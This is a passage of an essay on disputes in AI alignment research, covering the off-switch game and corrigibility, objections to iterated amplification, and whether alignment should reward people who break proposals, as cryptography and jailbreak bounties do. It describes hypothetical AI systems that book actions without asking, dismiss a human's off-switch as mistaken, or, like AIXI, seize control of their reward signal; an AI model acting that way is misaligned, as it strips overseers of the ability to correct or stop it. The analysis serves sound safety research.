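In the second dispute, both sides have correct mathematics but haven't agreed on what follows from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, concerns a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

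Stuart Russell, one of the authors, later gave an example. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Alice knows the value and will stop Rob if it is negative.

| Rob's choice | What happens | Expected value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | Average of −40 and 60 | 10 |
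| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Ask Alice | 60% chance that she agrees, worth 30 on average; 40% chance that she refuses, worth 0 | 18 |

Rob does best by asking Alice, because her decision protects it from the bad cases. This gives Rob a reason to leave the switch alone, even though nobody has told it to obey.

This works only if Alice is fairly reliable. If she chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, she rejects some good bookings and accepts some bad ones, and the value of asking falls to 18 − 26e. Once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and criticised the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

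Ryan Carey objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that programmers may also be wrong about what the robot should be uncertain about. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory of robots that learn what a person wants while trying to provide it.) Suppose Rob's programmers forget that hotels cost money, so Rob believes the booking is worth between 20 and 60. Booking at once and asking Alice first then both have an expected value of 40. If asking takes even a little of Alice's time, Rob will book without asking. If she reaches for the switch, Rob can only conclude that she is mistaken, because its programmers left it no way to believe the booking is bad.

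This refutes the hope that uncertainty alone will keep a robot under control, but not the theorem, which assumes that the robot's uncertainty is reasonable. People most need an off-switch when the programmers have made a serious mistake, and that may be when the robot loses its reason to respect the switch. Carey wanted systems that would still shut down as long as one small, carefully checked part worked, even if the programmers had got the rest wrong.

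Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a related objection that doesn't depend on a programming error of this kind. He calls it the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers because it is uncertain also has a reason to learn. Suppose Rob watches Alice long enough to conclude that the booking is worth between 5 and 15 to her. Booking and asking are now both worth 10, so Rob has nothing to gain by asking. This does no harm if Rob has learned correctly, but if its way of learning was flawed and the booking is really worth −20, Rob will make the booking anyway.

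*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley. It imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and would welcome advice on it, but nobody can persuade it that people don't want the paperclips.

Defenders of the approach reply that the objection's standard is impossible to meet. A rational agent that has learned what people want will eventually be able to tell when their instructions are mistaken, and no amount of initial uncertainty can make it keep deferring after that. They add that nobody should want it to, since by then it will serve people at least as well as their corrections would. If it has learned the wrong thing, they argue, the fault lies in how its designers set up the learning, which would be a problem for any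 AI that must learn human values.

The critics accept most of this reasoning but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect the designers to get the learning wrong, and they wanted corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction) as a backup for when that happens. A backup that works only if the designers have got everything else right would not help then. So the two sides mainly disagree about what an off-switch is for. Russell's group can defend the narrow claim that a well-designed agent will defer while it has something to learn, but Carey's objection succeeds if people rely on the result as a safeguard against bad design.

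Researchers have taken up these criticisms as further problems to work on, but they haven't agreed on whether the original idea survives them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, accepts Carey's result, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites both Carey and the article on fully updated deference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still treats incorrigibility as a problem to solve. One of its results is that a robot inferring a person's goal from her action can't become certain of that goal if the action would be equally sensible under two different goals, however rational the robot takes her to be.

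### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

The third dispute, over iterated amplification, has no verdict. Christiano once offered $10,000 for flaws in this approach. At each stage, the next AI learns to imitate a person working with many copies of the current one. Christiano hoped that if the first AI was safe and no stage introduced anything dangerous, developers could end up with a safe and very capable AI.

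In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long summary of his objections, and Christiano inserted replies between the paragraphs. The exchange is on MIRI's website. Yudkowsky warned that his objections might rest on a misunderstanding. Overall, he thought Christiano could answer each objection separately, but he saw no single version of the plan in which all the answers held at once.

His first specific objection was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. If thousands of good people each carry out one small step of a huge calculation without knowing its purpose, their goodness can't affect the result. Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts making a good whole. He thought particular kinds of optimisation made systems dangerous, and that he could build weak agents that avoided them, combine those agents without introducing any dangerous optimisation, and repeat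 the process.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the team would be clever enough. When Christiano challenged him to name something such a system couldn't do, Yudkowsky imagined agents who know only arithmetic, are bright enough to learn algebra, and work for one day before others replace them. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method of training neural networks, unless they were carrying out steps of a larger program they didn't understand. Christiano said the obvious way to convince him would be to run the experiment, although this one was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He hoped they could find simpler tasks on which their predictions differed.

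They disagreed similarly about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which Christiano had offered as a model for amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead from a position, trains a network to predict what the search will find, and then searches again with the better network. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo can keep improving because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a team of amplified assistants has only its own opinion of how well it is doing. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than a person who thought for an unlimited time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

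The longest part of the exchange was about imitation. Yudkowsky found it promising that an AI which imitated a good person exactly would have the person's good qualities and no hidden additional behavior. Other training methods don't offer that. If developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can easily check that the program solves it, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. But he thought exact imitation would require an AI that was already dangerously powerful, and that an inexact imitation could lose the guarantee very quickly.

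Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He planned instead to have a more capable AI inspect the work of a weaker one, and to use separate methods to find situations where an AI might fail badly. He said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible.

Yudkowsky had also thought the plan involved training a million predictors and comparing them to find the dishonest ones. Christiano agreed that a plan that made AI a million times slower would be hopeless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. But training a million predictors had been one of several possible techniques, and Christiano had since become pessimistic about it and preferred others.

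The exchange ended with Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreeing about how much the difficulties mattered. Yudkowsky thought that together they meant the plan couldn't work unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano accepted them as "legitimate difficulties" but argued that most of them would also apply to the alternatives, including MIRI's own research. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

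Progress in language models has since provided some evidence but hasn't settled the question. Yudkowsky had called faithful imitation of human behaviour a "pretty huge ask", and another commentator later argued that this progress made his objection look much weaker than it had in 2018. That is a fair point about how well AI can copy what people write, but Yudkowsky was asking for imitations that would keep a person's good character even inside an enormous bureaucracy of copies. Fluent writing doesn't show that an imitation would do this.

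The obfuscated arguments problem also counts against amplification. Barnes explained in 2020, in reply to a question, that a team can break a problem into questions the AI doesn't know how to answer, and that to an outsider this may look just like a good way of dividing the work. She planned to write a post about it. A later reader couldn't find the post and asked whether this problem was the main reason interest in amplification seemed to have fallen. Nobody in the thread gave a reason.

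Meanwhile Christiano had moved on to eliciting latent knowledge, and then to the Alignment Research Center's work on estimating how neural networks behave. He neither withdrew amplification nor produced a version that Yudkowsky accepted. Researchers still mention it as a standard approach to supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge.

### Why only debate was repaired

The first of debate's two advantages over amplification was that people could stand in for AI systems that didn't exist yet. Barnes and Christiano found the obfuscation problem by having people argue about physics, years before anyone could train language models to debate well. Nobody could test Yudkowsky's bottleneck for amplification with people, because it was about what a vast number of one-day workers would eventually invent. The off-switch dispute can only partly be checked. Anyone can check the calculations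 about Rob and the hotel, but not whether the designers of some future AI will leave the truth out of its beliefs.

Debate's second advantage was that Irving kept working on it. He co-wrote the 2018 proposal and both repairs, while moving from Google DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute and then elsewhere. Christiano reasonably left amplification for problems he thought more important, but nobody else was obliged to write the final report, and critics rarely want to spend years repairing a plan they never believed in. Researchers leaving a proposal for other work doesn't explain the off-switch dispute, since people are still publishing on assistance games.

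All three proposals changed in response to criticism, with very different effects. Each new version of debate came with a theorem and a list of conditions, so Barnes could say exactly which of her examples it failed to cover. Christiano's revisions to amplification were honest, and some were probably improvements, but they were shifts in what he found promising. When Yudkowsky criticised the million predictors, Christiano had already stopped relying on them. An objection like this can be right about the old version without affecting the new one, and the critic then has to start again. With the off-switch game, researchers mostly published new models with weaker assumptions and left the original theorem as it was.

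None of the disputes had a judge who could end it, as NIST could end SIKE's candidacy. In the amplification dispute, the two people best qualified to judge were the ones disagreeing. The lack of a judge mattered less for debate, because a proof can partly replace one. When Chen, Li and Xun found the error in the main theorem, nobody had to rely on their reputations to accept it. But no proof can settle whether stable arguments are common enough for debate to be useful, so Barnes and Irving can only wait for better experiments on that question.

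In the off-switch and amplification disputes, the two sides also disagreed about who had to prove what. Carey and Yudkowsky wanted a safeguard that would hold even if its designers made mistakes, so they considered a plausible way for it to fail a sufficient objection. Russell's defenders thought it was enough to show that the safeguard worked when the rest of the design was sound. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to describe one complete version of amplification that worked, while Christiano wanted to know whether any other approach was doing better. People who disagree about the burden of proof can accept the same facts and still reach opposite verdicts, especially when the proposal is vague.

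One defence is that open disputes are normal in a young field. Yudkowsky made much the same point at the end of his critique. He would have found it odd to expect a workable plan for aligning a powerful AI in 2018, and he considered it a large achievement to have an idea that dealt with even one real difficulty. If critics could have forced a withdrawal whenever they found a serious flaw, work on debate might have ended in 2020, before either repair.

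This is a good reason not to demand early verdicts, but it doesn't explain why so little is recorded about the current state of these disputes. A researcher new to debate can read the objection, two formal answers, the conditions each answer requires, and Barnes's reasons for still not being satisfied. For amplification, the same researcher can read the 2018 exchange, but will struggle to find out which of the difficulties Christiano accepted anyone has since overcome, or whether he would still defend the plan.

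## Should alignment reward breakers as cryptography does?

The disputes over amplification and the off-switch game might have ended sooner if a sponsor had paid some people to attack the proposals and others to judge the attacks. The argument for doing this comes from cryptography and has four premises:

1. Surviving attack is evidence for a proposal only if able people tried to break it.
2. Able people will try only if it pays.
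3. Judges can recognise a successful break.
4. Alignment now pays too little for one.

Different authors have made different parts of this argument. According to the wiki page *AI safety mindset*, researchers should presume that every idea is flawed, including their own next one, until it has survived a sustained attack. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website, explains that designers can't do all the attacking themselves because some people who invent ciphers can't imagine wanting them to fail. When asked what could go wrong, such a person may answer that the encryption is so strong that users who lose their password will never get their data back. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, worries that a movement to solve certain problems with advanced AI could create a group of people whose livelihoods and status depend on having good solutions.

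The premise about pay appears in *Security Mindset*, a post by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000. In the author's experience, the best predictor of the number of security defects in an organisation's software was how strongly its leaders supported and rewarded security work. The post recommends bug bounties as a model for AI safety.

*AI safety mindset* argues that once someone has formalised a proposal, a critic can show why it is wrong in a way that compels agreement. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) go further in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They think people can often agree on how good a philosophical argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion.

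The complaint that critics get too little reward is also recent. Schaeffer and colleagues raised it about machine learning in 2025, when they proposed a conference track for refutations. The organisers of the planned Alignment journal raised it in 2026 about expert reviewing on alignment forums.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a proposal has a serious flaw, and a sponsor offers a prize for finding it. Let q be the chance that somebody claims the prize if the flaw exists. If nobody does, the chance that the proposal is flawed anyway is:

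0.9 × (1 − q) / (0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1)

If 900 of 1,000 proposals are flawed and entrants find a flaw in one in ten of those, they break 90. The other 810 flawed proposals survive alongside the 100 sound ones, so a surviving proposal is 89% likely to be flawed. If entrants find a flaw in nine in ten, only 90 flawed proposals survive, and the likelihood falls to 47%.

The sponsor learns almost nothing from a contest that attracted weak attackers, as the first premise implies. Even when excellent attackers find no flaw, the chance that one exists is still about 50%. To bring that chance below 10%, entrants would have to find nearly 99% of the flaws that exist. SIKE suggests how hard that is. Its underlying protocol survived for 11 years in a field full of capable attackers, even though the theorem eventually used to break it had been available since Kani published it in 1997.

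Running more contests helps if the entrants try different things. If each contest independently has a one in ten chance of success, it takes 22 of them to provide as much evidence as one contest with a nine in ten chance. If everyone tries the same familiar attacks, the later contests add very little.

A valid counterexample refutes a claim no matter who found it or how quickly. A sponsor who wants to find flaws can therefore open a contest to anyone. But if the contest is meant to reassure people, the sponsor needs to know who entered and what they tried.

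### Schneier's objection to cracking contests

Companies have often offered prizes for breaking their products, hoping to reassure customers. Bruce Schneier, who had helped design the cipher Twofish, argued in the cryptography and security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1998) that these contests are a terrible way to demonstrate security. He gave three reasons.

Most contests have arbitrary rules that restrict what attackers can see and define success narrowly. A real cryptanalyst may assume knowledge of everything except the secret, and counts any result that shows a system is weaker than advertised. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering the original text. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by several methods, but nobody won the prize.

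Schneier also objected that nobody controls the analysis in a contest. If ten people each spend 100 hours, they may all have tried the same things, or none of them may have been competent. He compared this to offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his house and steals a book. If no one succeeds, perhaps no capable burglar heard about the offer. A similar thing happened in alignment when a LessWrong user offered $1,000 to anyone who could change his view and got no takers. He had put the offer on his profile page, and one of the people he told about it had not seen it before.

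His last reason was that prizes are poor incentives. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate for a competent cryptanalyst, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, and somebody else may win it. He thought analysts did better to take paid work or study systems they could publish papers about.

A mailing-list reply, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that some people who can break a product will keep quiet until it ships, when the break will be worth more than the prize. This also lowers q. If entrants find 90% of flaws but report only half of those they find, the chance of a flaw after the prize goes unclaimed is 83%, instead of 47%. Withholding is a greater danger for jailbreaks, which criminals can use, than for an error in a theorem about debate.

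Schneier was running a contest himself, with $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish by anyone other than its designers. Entrants had the complete algorithm, and the prize would go to the strongest result, whether or not it recovered a key or met any other fixed definition of success. He also approved of the RSA challenges, which included prizes for factoring large numbers, because researchers already wanted to do this and the contests drew attention to their work.

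His argument does count against treating an unclaimed jailbreak bounty as proof that a safeguard works. *Security Mindset* is more hopeful, and suggests that if nobody claimed a billion-dollar bounty for information about rogue AI projects, this would be some evidence that no such projects remained. By the calculation above, it would be good evidence only if people with the information were very likely to come forward.

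### Money without reputation

Most payments for breaks in alignment are low by Schneier's standard. Anthropic's public demo paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of attacks, which would have cost $462,500 at his 1998 rate of $125 an hour. Adjusted for inflation, that rate would now be roughly twice as high. The first Critique-a-Thon's prize fund came to about $12 per critique, which covers less than six minutes at the 1998 rate. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge could match his rate for people who already knew the subject well, but it mainly rewarded building proposals rather than breaking them.

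But people do attack proposals without a prize. Roger's critique of contrast-consistent search, Barnes and Christiano's work on obfuscated arguments, and Carey's objection to the off-switch game all appeared without one, though research salaries may have paid for some of the work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner weren't competing for a bounty when they broke the defences against adversarial examples. "Only if it pays" is therefore too strong if it refers to money. The premise is more plausible if it counts publications, reputation and jobs as rewards, and if the claim is that more people will make a sustained attempt when they can expect some of these.

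Some critics can't accept money. The organisers of the Alignment journal expect their payments to reviewers to exclude most people who work for government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and some graduate students on education visas. They plan to let these reviewers direct the money to a charity, but acknowledge that this is a much weaker incentive.

The bounties with non-disclosure agreements mostly offer money without reputation. That probably suits professional testers better than academics, who need work they can show a hiring committee.

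If employers have followed the advice in *AI safety mindset*, finding breaks has helped at least some people get hired in alignment. It describes strong candidates as people who can pinpoint flaws in proposals, and one of its examples is a flaw in utility indifference, the idea behind the formula for a shutdown button. It also describes an initiation at MIRI in which a new researcher writes a short program that would do something useful, or destroy the world, if it ran on an impossibly powerful computer. Senior staff then argue about what the program would really do. This is evidence that MIRI valued the skill, but it doesn't show how many people got jobs by breaking a published proposal.

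### Breaks that a contest could judge today

A contest could now judge two kinds of break with few disputes. One is a jailbreak of a fixed model with a fixed list of forbidden requests. The other is a flaw in a formal scheme, which mathematicians can check. *AI safety mindset* gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the designers would control the signal and so train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Because Hutter had specified the design completely, nobody could answer that he had meant something else.

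A contest could also pay people to repeat an experiment using an analysis agreed in advance, as long as the judges ruled only on the result, not on its interpretation. Judging worst-case counterexamples requires more discretion, as the Alignment Research Center found.

Disputed premises are the difficult case because nobody can rule on questions such as whether future agents will have settled goals. Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to reward good arguments about such questions. Their dataset has 951 critiques of short positions on topics that include AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position, how much it damages that target, and whether its claims are correct. They also gave it an overall score.

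One critique disputes the claim that approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, frees voters from thinking about strategy. Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose, she does better to vote only for A. Four raters scored the damage from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. They could thus agree that the objection was sound but limited without deciding whether approval voting is a good system.

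A contest could use scores like these to pay for a strong objection to an alignment plan without ruling that the plan will fail. But one person rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the totals imply that at least 444 critiques have only one rating. The raters also discussed their large disagreements and sometimes revised their scores, so judges who have never met would probably agree less. A commenter on *an alignment journal coming soon* asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, which the commenter expected reviewers to find especially hard to judge. The journal's organisers replied that its scope was still a big question.

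### Objections to paying breakers

Most alignment proposals are presented as incomplete, so breaking one may be easy and teach people little. Few ideas survive even a week of criticism. The Alignment Research Center paid builders for this reason. *AI safety mindset* assumes that nobody yet knows how to solve the whole problem, and asks researchers to collect ideas with well-understood consequences instead of claiming a solution. A forum commenter has suggested that the ease of breaking proposals also explains why critics gain little status. In the commenter's view, whoever solves alignment will be famous, but a critic annoys people and shows no special talent if nearly every proposal is easy to break.

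This is a good argument against a large prize for any flaw in any proposal, but it is much weaker against a prize that starts small and grows, which is how *Security Mindset* recommends running bounties. If someone breaks a proposal for $200, the sponsor has spent very little and saved other people from building on it. If the proposal survives until the prize reaches $50,000, a break has become scarce and worth paying for. Sponsors can also limit large prizes to claims a developer relies on, or to flaws many proposals share. Critics shouldn't be paid for a flaw the proposer has already conceded unless they show that it is more serious than the proposer thought.

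Rewarding attacks may also drive newcomers away. Someone who expects public humiliation may keep a half-formed idea private, even a good one. Yudkowsky's dialogue could have this effect, since it divides people into those with deep security skills and those who may never acquire them, though he warns readers with social anxiety not to assume they lack the talent.

But many newcomers get too little criticism. The LessWrong user with the unclaimed $1,000 offer had posted proposals hoping somebody would point out the flaws, and people often didn't respond. Organisers can also make criticism less threatening by inviting attacks only on proposals that their authors have entered, and by paying for precision rather than severity. For the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, the journal's organisers offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a public summary of it,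 including its weaknesses. They had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel, but there was very little conflict. These papers had all passed review, though, and authors whose work was fatally flawed might have reacted worse.

Some breaks are also unsafe to publish, such as a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. A prize sponsor could make such an attack more widely available. *AI safety mindset* urges designers to show their safety schemes to outside experts, but it also acknowledges that researchers shouldn't share every discovery about how to build advanced AI.

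Only some breaks need to be kept secret, however. A proof that a debate protocol rejects honest arguments is of no use to a criminal. For a dangerous jailbreak, the sponsor could immediately announce that a break exists, name the finder and publish a hash of the full report. Once the details were safe to release, anyone could check them against the hash to confirm who found what and when, so the finder would still get credit, though late. Refusing to pay wouldn't keep the flaw secret either, because someone else may find it and get a better offer for it.

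### What a workable reward would need

A workable reward requires a stated claim and threat model. Without these, the proposer can answer a break by denying having made the claim, as several researchers did when Soares criticised their plans. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate meets this condition because it has a theorem with explicit assumptions. For a less precise plan, a funder could ask the proposer to name one result that would make them abandon it, and offer the prize for that result. The funder would have to insist on an answer, since proposers have a reason to stay vague when vague plans are harder to refute.

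The judge should be independent of both sides and agree to the rules before anyone enters. OpenAI partly did this in its Kaggle contest by including people from a rival company and a government institute on the panel. Where experts disagree about the whole approach, the sponsor could appoint one from each camp and publish both sets of reasons, even if the two don't agree on a verdict.

Judges also need to be paid, because the critique contests found critics more easily than judges. Under the Alignment journal's draft rates, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600, and an excellent one, delivered two weeks early with a public summary, would earn $1,500. The journal's organisers think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate a typical US research paper costs to produce. Three analysts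 attacking a proposal full-time for two weeks, at $250 an hour, would cost $60,000. A laboratory could justify spending that much on a plan it intends to rely on, though it would be too much to spend on every forum post.

Critics should be paid for breaking a proposal, whether or not they can repair it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error in the debate theorem, corrected it and became co-authors. A critic who found the same error but had no correction would still have stopped people from relying on a false result. Schneier's Twofish prize is a good model for a proposal that nobody can break completely, because rewarding the best partial attack gives people a reason to publish one.

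Finally, the sponsor should keep a public record that links the proposal to each break and its outcome: withdrawn, repaired, successfully defended or still unresolved. Anyone who downloads the proposal should see a link to this record. The record should also include failed attacks, with the time spent and the methods tried, because estimates of q depend on them. A notice that a proposal has gone unbroken for 400 days would be misleading if nobody had tried to break it for more than an afternoon.

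### Critiques written by AI systems

AI systems may soon change the cost of all this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) is a report by the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, who gave an AI-written review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 each. The system examined each paper in stages, using tools to run code and search the literature, and then criticised its own draft. Human reviewers still assessed every paper, and the AI gave no score or recommendation.

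Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and programme committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

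These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and authors were more enthusiastic than the committee. Biswas and colleagues also inserted errors into published papers and found that their system caught substantially more of them than a simple prompt to a language model. But an inserted error is usually easier to define than a mistaken premise in an alignment plan. In a 2026 survey of AI tools, the Alignment journal's organisers similarly judged language models to be good at finding small mistakes that an expert can quickly check, and weaker at questions that require understanding a whole long document. They knew of no independent, systematic comparison of the specialised reviewing services.

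The evidence is less encouraging for arguments that nobody can test. Models wrote 478 of the critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, and these were disproportionately weak, partly because the researchers looked for critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed.

One example shows how an AI judge can fail. A philosophical argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters through the second premise, which makes her moral beliefs true. Three human experts scored the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Showing models worked examples prevented some failures of this kind, but not all. Both this test and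 the AAAI reviews used models from 2025, so current systems may do better.

An AI system might be more useful as a referee between people. The journal's survey describes a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu in which the author and the reviewer each try to convince an AI arbitrator. They argue that following a dispute, given both sides' arguments, is easier than writing a review from scratch, and that current models can already follow one reliably. Their experiments concern a real paper that a conference had rejected. Letting a model settle a dispute like the one over amplification would be a bigger step, because the human experts disagree about what would count as an answer.

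If models can find most checkable errors for a few dollars, sponsors won't need to offer people much for finding them. They could instead pay judges to sort through what might be thousands of plausible objections, and reward people who find flaws that models miss. Sponsors should also be careful about what they infer when models find nothing, because 1,000 runs of the same model aren't independent attacks and may all miss the same flaw.
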